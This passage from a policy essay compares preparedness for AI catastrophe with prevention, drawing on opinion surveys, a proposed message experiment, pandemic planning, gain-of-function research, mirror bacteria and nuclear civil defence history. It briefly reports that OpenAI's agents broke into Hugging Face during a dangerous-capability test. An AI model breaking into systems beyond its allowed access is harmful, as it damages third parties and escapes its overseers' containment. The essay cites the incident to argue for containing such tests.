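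Other evidence suggests that people who fear extinction usually want more restrictions. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79 per cent of the most knowledgeable group thought potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of the least knowledgeable. The most knowledgeable were also more likely to want no development, either ever or until AI is proven safe (72 per cent against 49). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in the 2023 survey data that people who saw greater risk from AI were more likely to support both slowing it and banning advanced forms.

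That study is also relevant to who should deliver a preparedness message. Support for restrictions was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among people who trusted AI companies. A competent public emergency plan could help prevention if it raises trust in government, while a resilience programme that improves an AI company's reputation could harm prevention. These are correlations from a single survey, so they can't show that changing people's trust would change their views of a ban.

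A warning can therefore fail to recruit people without making them fatalistic, and there is much better evidence for the failure to recruit than for the fatalism. Campaigners who use extinction slogans could reduce both risks by saying in the same message what governments can do.

### Regulation, readiness and a pause

Americans like regulation a little more than a pause, and a temporary pause much more than a permanent ban. The table draws on different surveys, so only the Bryson Gillette rows are directly comparable with each other.

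| Proposal | Support among American adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
| Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
| Never developing superhuman AI | 30% | Bryson Gillette, 2025 |
| Regulation that slows AI development | 71% | *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2023 data |
| Kill switch and incident reporting | Supported in focus groups, no figures | Engagious, 2026 |

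The nine-point penalty for asking for a pause is small. A pause was one of the three most popular approaches among women, people without a degree and households earning under $50,000. The word "until" probably helps, since it lets people who want the benefits of AI also support a pause. A September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults found that most wanted to slow AI and very few wanted to stop it completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and that many hoped for medical discoveries.

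This is the fear of a rival racing ahead, as in the earlier game between two powers, and it has little to do with accepting disaster. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups also worried that nothing would hold China back if America regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. A campaign for a halt may therefore gain more by explaining how inspectors would check on China than by attacking emergency plans.

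It isn't yet clear from polls whether preparedness wins public support more easily than prevention, because none of these surveys reports figures on support for both emergency plans and a pause. Concrete readiness measures appeal to people who distrust regulation, but large majorities already support strict limits on developers. In an AP-NORC poll conducted the same month as the CBS poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

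Politicians can ignore such majorities because few people rank AI among the most important problems. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people placed it below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials largely decide issues the public cares little about. If so, voters' stated support for a pause or for stockpiles is a poor guide to whether either will become policy.

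### An experiment to compare the messages

Researchers could test the dispute directly by randomly assigning adults to six groups. The first would read about something other than AI, and the second would read a warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Every other group would read the same warning with something added:

- The prevention group would read how governments could halt dangerous development, with inspections to check that everyone complied.
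- The "if" group would read an emergency plan for use if prevention failed.
- The "when" group would read the same plan, written for when disaster came.
- The combined group would read both the prevention text and the "if" plan.

Neutral facts about AI would keep the texts equally long, and questions on other subjects would hide the purpose of the study.

A survey would measure fatalism better if it asked participants to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if governments did nothing and the chance if they tried hard to prevent it, rather than asking what will happen. Someone who answered 40 and 10 per cent would be worried but not fatalistic, while someone who answered 40 and 38 would think that government action made almost no difference, which is close to the strict definition of an inevitability claim.

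Participants would then rate their support for a pause and for an emergency plan, and divide a fixed sum of public money between prevention and preparedness. They could also give part of their payment to a group campaigning for either, or send a message to their representative. Asking how well they thought the plan would work would help separate the two ways preparedness might harm prevention. If support for a pause fell mainly among people who trusted the plan, that would suggest moral hazard. If it fell among people who thought nothing would work, the critics' charge of fatalism would be right.

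| Comparison | What critics of preparedness talk predict | What its defenders predict |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against no AI text | More support for a pause | More worry, but less belief that governments can prevent a catastrophe |
| "If" plan against the warning alone | Less support for a pause | As much support, or more |
| "When" plan against "if" plan | Less belief that governments can prevent a catastrophe | Little difference |
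| Prevention text against "if" plan | Much more support for a pause | Little difference, with the plan doing better among people who dislike regulation |
| Both texts against the prevention text alone | The plan weakens the prevention message | The plan leaves it as strong or strengthens it |

People who want resilience instead of restrictions might also expect a good preparedness plan to reduce support for a pause, but they could see that drop in support as sensible.

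The sample has to be large because the effects in earlier experiments were small. Suppose 64 per cent of people support a pause after reading the warning alone. Researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change, after allowing for five comparisons. The total would be 13,200, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues recruited. If support turned out equal across the groups, the margin of error would be about three points, small enough to rule out a serious loss of support from reading one text.

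Testing whether effects last would be harder. Battiston and colleagues reached about a quarter of their participants a second time. At that rate, each group would shrink to roughly 575 people, too few to detect changes much smaller than ten points. Researchers would need to pay people well to return, and could send them a similar text every week until then to imitate the repetition in public debate.

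The study should also sample officials, such as legislative staff and emergency planners, because the Senate hearings suggest that beliefs about inevitability can affect what legislators think possible. These officials would read the same texts and divide a realistic budget between an office that inspects AI developers and one that plans for emergencies. Few would take part, so the study could detect only a large effect, but a large effect on budgets is what the critics fear.

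## What pandemic preparedness and nuclear civil defence did to prevention

Governments have prepared for nuclear war since about 1950 and for outbreaks of unfamiliar diseases since the late 1990s. Both efforts lasted long enough to shape ministries, budgets and treaties, effects that survey experiments cannot measure. The two cases give limited support to the claim that preparedness displaces prevention. Pandemic planners neglected the sources of new diseases, but nobody has shown that their plans took money from work on those sources. Some strategists wanted civil defence to make nuclear threats more credible, but its publicity helped campaigners who wanted to abolish the weapons.

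### "Not if, but when"

Andrew Lakoff, a sociologist at the University of Southern California, traces pandemic preparedness to nuclear civil defence in his book *Unprepared* (2017). *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* (2018), an essay on the book, summarises his account that preparedness began in the early Cold War, when American civil defence officials planned for the aftermath of a Soviet attack. Officials later applied the same methods to earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, and from the 1990s to infectious disease.

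In *Casualties of preparedness*, an interview by Manjari Mahajan (2020), Lakoff explains that American officials feared terrorists might obtain anthrax or smallpox from former Soviet stocks, so they borrowed simulation exercises, early warning devices and stockpiling from security planning. In 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) revised its International Health Regulations to require every member state to be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, but nobody funded this.

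Public health officials ordinarily use statistics about past illness to decide where clean water or clinics would save the most lives. Preparedness planners imagine a single disaster, act it out, and look for weaknesses in the systems that keep a country running. This lets them plan for events that have no statistical record, as AI planners also have to. Critics worry that the method leaves out the conditions that cause outbreaks. The editors of *Cultural Anthropology* asked how a vocabulary of preparedness had come to "supplant" one of prevention in American agencies. In the article they were introducing, *The generic biothreat or, how we became unprepared* (2008), Lakoff made the milder claim that for officials the problem of infectious disease was "no longer only one of prevention".

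In work on preparing for school shootings, Canter writes that preparedness "presumes the inevitability of an undesirable future". The anthropologist Carlo Caduff studied how people describe pandemics as inevitable in *The Pandemic Perhaps* (2015). He used the term "pandemic prophecy" for the scientific story that a deadly outbreak, probably of influenza, was all but certain. In that story, a mild outbreak never counts against the prediction, because it is treated as a stand-in for the pandemic still to come.

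The prediction of another pandemic was reasonable, though without a date it was hard to refute. Influenza pandemics had come in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed in 2020, though a coronavirus caused it. Planners also prepared for disasters that they considered unlikely. In 1999 American biodefence experts agreed that smallpox was the first biological threat to address. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff quotes Donald Henderson, who had led the worldwide vaccination campaign against the disease, as saying, "The likelihood of an attack is small." Henderson wanted to prepare because an attack would be a catastrophe.

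Calling a pandemic inevitable did not always mean giving up on prevention. An article on American influenza planning, published by Tudor Rose, describes the next pandemic as "an inevitable event" but identifies the first line of defence as monitoring influenza viruses in animals and trying to control or eliminate them there.

### Neglect of the sources of disease

Most new human diseases start when a pathogen passes from an animal to a person, which scientists call spillover. In *Prevention of zoonotic spillover*, Markotter, Mettenleiter and colleagues (2023) distinguish prevention, which makes spillover less likely, from preparedness and response, which limit the damage afterwards. They say that spillover prevention has got "lost in overall preparedness discussions", partly because health officials also use the word "prevention" for stopping a small outbreak from growing. Markotter and colleagues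 would rather call that containment. *The ethical considerations of primordial pandemic prevention from a one health perspective* (2025) quotes a similar complaint from the United Nations-backed panel on biodiversity, that existing pandemic prevention relies on "containment and control after a disease has emerged".

Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, object to plans under which governments act "only after humans get sick". Their main example is a September 2020 report by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the WHO and the World Bank, which discusses vaccines, drugs and tests at length but does not mention preventing spillover. They also cite a panel of the G20 group of large economies that considered only how to finance work after spillover. These omissions matter because both bodies advised governments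 during the worst pandemic in a century. But the board's job was preparedness, so the omission in its report doesn't show that its members thought spillover unstoppable.

Markotter and colleagues suspect that prevention is neglected for a political reason. Ministers find it easier to pay for a problem that has appeared than for one that might not, and nobody sees the outbreak that a successful programme prevented. But Markotter and colleagues also point out that governments spend vast sums to prevent terrorism and road accidents, so this can't be the whole explanation. Preventing spillover is also difficult because it means changing how people in many countries farm, trade and clear land.

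The best-known costing of such work is *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (Dobson, Pimm and colleagues, 2020).

| Measure | Annual cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the wildlife trade | 0.25–0.75 |
| Programmes to reduce spillover | 0.12–0.34 |
| Early detection and control | 0.22–0.28 |
| Reducing spillover through livestock | 0.48–0.85 |
| Halving deforestation | 1.53–9.59 |
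| Ending the wild meat trade in China | 19.4 |
| Total | 22.0–31.2 |

Subtracting the benefit of lower carbon emissions reduces the total to between $17.7 billion and $26.9 billion. Early detection and control would mostly count as preparedness under Markotter and colleagues' definition, so even this list includes both prevention and preparedness.

Dobson and colleagues calculated how effective the measures would have to be to justify their cost. They assumed a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic like COVID-19, damage of $11.5 trillion if one happened, and spending of $30.7 billion a year. To reduce the average annual loss by as much as they cost, the measures would have to lower the chance from 1 per cent to about 0.73 per cent, a reduction of 27 per cent. Under other assumptions the required reduction ranged from 12 to 76 per cent. Dobson and colleagues called their work a sketch,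 because nobody knew how far the measures would lower the risk.

Bernstein and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, averaged the losses from new animal viruses since 1918 instead of relying on one pandemic. Adjusted to today's population, those viruses kill 3.3 million people in an average year. At the lowest value they put on a life, avoiding those deaths would be worth $350 billion a year, while prevention would cost about $20 billion. Their conclusion that even a 1 per cent reduction in risk would be worth the cost holds at their higher values, but at the lowest, prevention would have to cut deaths by nearly 6 per cent to justify its cost through lives saved alone. The average also depends heavily on the 1918 influenza. Without it, expected deaths fall to 0.4 million a year and the lowest value of avoiding them to about $40 billion, so prevention would have to halve the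 deaths.

Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, dispute the evidence that spillover is increasing. Dobson and colleagues state that two new viruses a year have passed into humans for a century. Bell and colleagues reply that the source for this figure dated viruses by their discovery, which depends on laboratories and funding as well as on new infections. They also question how much forest protection would have done against Nipah virus, which killed pig farmers in Malaysia in the late 1990s. Mango trees on the first affected farm attracted fruit bats that can fly very long distances.

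These are serious objections to the claim that deforestation drives pandemics. They weaken Bernstein and colleagues' averages less, because those averages would justify spending on prevention even if outbreaks had not become more common, provided the measures worked. Bell and colleagues also describe the $22–31 billion as spending on deforestation, but most of it is the cost of ending China's wild meat trade.

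None of this shows that preparedness took money from prevention. Dobson and Bernstein compare the cost of prevention with the damage from pandemics, not with the benefit of spending the same sum on vaccines or hospitals. Preparedness was also short of money and attention. In *Disaster response expert explains why the U.S. wasn't more prepared*, Lakoff told Lewis that it had been a challenge to get political authorities, and even some public health authorities, to take preparedness seriously.

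The American government also funded spillover work while building up preparedness. Its PREDICT programme, which ran from 2009 to 2020, looked for dangerous viruses in animals and people in 31 countries. Dobson and colleagues put its cost at $200 million over ten years. One example of spillover prevention comes from Bangladesh, where bamboo skirts kept bats from contaminating the palm sap that people drink. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* (2023) warns that spillover programmes depend on governments' changing priorities, which threaten stockpiles as much as spillover research. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025, after years of talks about preparedness, includes an article on prevention.

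COVID-19 gives the critics a better argument about how institutions learn. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had some of the worst outcomes among wealthy countries, while South Korea (ninth), Singapore (24th) and New Zealand (35th) did much better. Lakoff told Mahajan that the index had left out factors such as a working welfare state and whether a president believed in expert knowledge. In Public Books' *Succeeding through Failure*, he agreed with an interviewer that it is hard for preparedness to fail by its own standard, because a failure becomes a reason for more preparedness.

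An AI incident could have the same effect if the official inquiry examined only how fast the response team moved and not why anyone was running the system. The pandemic comparison is weaker evidence for prevention, however, because South Korea and New Zealand did well through better preparedness. They contained a virus that had already spilled over to humans rather than preventing the spillover.

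### Pathogens that nobody makes and pathogens that somebody makes

"Not if, but when" suits natural pathogens because nobody decides to create them. People and animals come into contact constantly in forests, farms and markets, and Bernstein and colleagues accept that some spillover will "inevitably occur" whatever governments do. Frontier AI systems, by contrast, exist because identifiable companies choose to spend years and large sums building them. Drills, stockpiles and hotlines borrowed from pandemic planning may be useful for AI, but a planner who also adopts "not if, but when" treats those companies' decisions as natural events. The comparison with natural pathogens improves once a dangerous model has spread, since nobody can then recall every copy.

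Scientists can also make pathogens, and here governments and researchers have tried prevention at the source.

| Hazard | Who creates it | What prevention at the source requires |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic virus | Nobody | Changes to farming, forestry and wildlife trade in many countries |
| Virus altered to spread more easily | A small number of specialised laboratories | Funders withhold money, or laboratories stop |
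| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Researchers and funders decline to create them |
| Frontier AI | A few companies that earn large revenues from it | Companies hold back, or governments make them |

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters defended the work as preparedness, arguing that if scientists knew which mutations let the virus spread between mammals, they could watch for them in birds and develop vaccines early. Critics replied that an accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prepare for. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, which made accidents seem more likely.

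That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, though officials later exempted about half of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system of expert review. The pause applied only to federally funded work, and the government asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily, so how much the pause lowered the risk is unknown. But it showed that a government can stop a line of research for three years while it works out rules, even when the researchers say the work will save lives.

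The case is also the critics' clearest example of preparedness doing harm, because preparing for a danger meant creating a new one. The nearest equivalent in AI is research that deliberately brings out dangerous abilities to measure them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of that kind. Such tests may still be necessary, since a company can't guard against abilities it hasn't found, but developers need to contain them as carefully as laboratories contain viruses.

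Scientists called for a halt much earlier in the case of mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that people's immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit. The scientists, including Kate Adamala, a biologist who had herself worked towards a mirror cell, recommended that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe.

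They reached that view partly by examining the possible defences. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror versions of existing antibiotics, but nobody could treat the world's wild animals, forests and crops. Asking how well society could cope therefore strengthened the case for prevention, the opposite of what moral hazard would predict.

Krueger and MIRI make much the same argument about superintelligence, but the scientists had an easier task. They thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. No company was selling them, no country was racing to make them, and most of their promised benefits could come from mirror molecules without a living cell. Their appeal had no legal force. Their example suggests that researchers can give up a dangerous goal before reaching it, but not that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would do the same.

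### Whether shelters made nuclear war thinkable

Nuclear weapons also have identifiable makers, but these weapons already existed when governments began planning for civil defence, so prevention meant avoiding war and limiting or abolishing the weapons. Critics charged that shelters made war thinkable, and some supporters of civil defence made a similar point. The American strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a country whose people could survive an attack could make more credible threats, for example to defend its allies. The sociologist Guy Oakes concluded in *The Imaginary War* (1994) that American civil defence in the 1950s was largely a way of managing public fear so that people would accept nuclear deterrence.

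Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill 40 million people, shelters would save 10 million of them, and the chance of war is 1 per cent a year. Shelters would then reduce average deaths from 400,000 a year to 300,000. But if they made leaders bolder and raised the chance of war to 1.5 per cent, average deaths would rise to 450,000. With these numbers, shelters save lives on average only if they raise the chance of war by less than a third.

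Historians can't measure that probability, but two pieces of evidence about leaders are useful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy asked his civil defence chief, Steuart Pittman, whether officials could evacuate the areas near Cuba before an American invasion, and learned that little could be done in time. A president considering an attack did care whether his own people had protection, which is the first step in the critics' argument. But the Central Intelligence Agency examined the much larger Soviet programme in 1978 and judged that it would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. The agency was judging their motives from outside, but it had reason to take the threat seriously.

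The public's response also limited the effect. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked Congress for more than $200 million for civil defence and urged families to protect themselves. Polls found wide support for public shelters. Yet few families built their own, according to the historian Kenneth Rose's *One Nation Underground* (2001), and the next year Congress granted only a small part of what Kennedy requested. People can evidently approve of protection without relying on it, so their approval is weak evidence that they have stopped worrying.

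Civil defence drills also gave protesters something to refuse. In 1955 New York police arrested Dorothy Day, the founder of the Catholic Worker movement, and more than 20 others who sat in a park instead of taking shelter during a national drill. By 1960 the protests drew hundreds of people, including many mothers with children, and the government held its last such drill in 1961. The historian Dee Garrison, in *Bracing for Armageddon* (2006), credits the protesters with helping to discredit civil defence and build the wider peace movement. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fear of fallout, which had helped to sell shelters, also built support for the ban, but most accounts give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis and the years of talks that led to the treaty.

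The pattern recurred under President Reagan. American officials had developed "crisis relocation" plans to move some 150 million people out of cities and other likely targets if war seemed near, and in 1982 Reagan asked for $4.2 billion over seven years for civil defence. That January the Los Angeles Times had quoted a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, as saying Americans could survive by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." Many cities and counties refused to take part in relocation planning, and the government dropped it in the mid-1980s.

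Polls in 1982 put support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons at around 70 per cent, and that autumn voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held referendums. Relocation plans and the remark about shovels gave campaigners vivid evidence that officials were contemplating a nuclear war. Campaigners could also point to the new missiles the administration was building and its loose talk about limited nuclear war.

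### "Protect and Survive" and the reply to it

The British government largely abandoned civil defence in 1968. In the 1970s officials prepared a booklet, *Protect and Survive*, and short films telling households how to build a refuge under a sloping door, store food and water, and wrap and label the dead. They meant to release the material only when war seemed near. After journalists reported its existence in early 1980, the government put the booklet on sale that May.

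In January the military historian Michael Howard had written to The Times to argue for civil defence. NATO had just decided to station American cruise missiles in Britain, which would make the country a target, and Howard thought Britain's nuclear deterrent would look like a bluff if the government could not protect its people. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet whose title, *Protest and Survive*, parodied the government's. He argued that civil defence planning made the public used to the idea of a limited nuclear war, that the missiles made one more likely, and that protest was "the only realistic form of civil defence".

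Thompson argued that preparedness conceded catastrophe, but his attack also made the plan famous. Artists soon ridiculed the booklet's domestic detail, which was easy to mock. Raymond Briggs's *When the Wind Blows* (1982) is a comic strip about a retired couple who follow the official advice and die of radiation sickness. The government's own exercises also gave campaigners alarming material. Square Leg, held in September 1980, was based on an imagined attack of about 200 megatons, which by published estimates would have killed some 29 million people, more than half the population.

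Officials planned a further national exercise, Hard Rock, for the autumn of 1982. Roughly 20 of the 54 county councils in England and Wales refused to take part, and in July the government called it off. Here the campaign for prevention disrupted preparedness. The victory was partial, because ministers issued regulations the next year that required councils to plan for civil defence. AI campaigners may likewise gain more by publicising emergency plans than by asking officials not to write them, because an official estimate of the harm from an AI disaster might move people as the Hugging Face breach moved Engagious's focus groups.

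The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from about 4,000 national members in 1979 to roughly 100,000 by the mid-1980s. The growth began in the year the government's civil defence booklet *Protect and Survive* appeared, but the booklet's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, a few weeks before the press began to write about the booklet, and the missiles arrived in 1983.

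Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in West Germany and the Netherlands, where no government booklet had caused a comparable scandal. This rough comparison suggests that the missiles were enough to produce a mass movement without such a scandal. In Britain, the booklet probably made the danger easier to picture and gave local groups something to campaign about. But historians can document how campaigners used it much more easily than they can count the people who joined because of it.

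Membership is also a poor guide to public opinion. In the British Social Attitudes survey of 1983, only about a fifth of respondents wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The Labour Party, which had promised to give them up, lost that year's election heavily, though for many other reasons as well. Publicity about preparedness can help to mobilise a minority even if most people remain unpersuaded.

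A government can pursue preparedness and prevention together for decades, as Sweden did. It built shelter places for most of its population, abandoned its own nuclear weapons programme and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Its chief disarmament negotiator, Alva Myrdal, spent years at Geneva pressing the superpowers to stop testing and cut their arsenals, and shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize. Sweden could not stop a war between the superpowers alone, so it had good reason to prepare for one. Most governments are in a similar position with frontier AI, because the companies that build it are in other countries.
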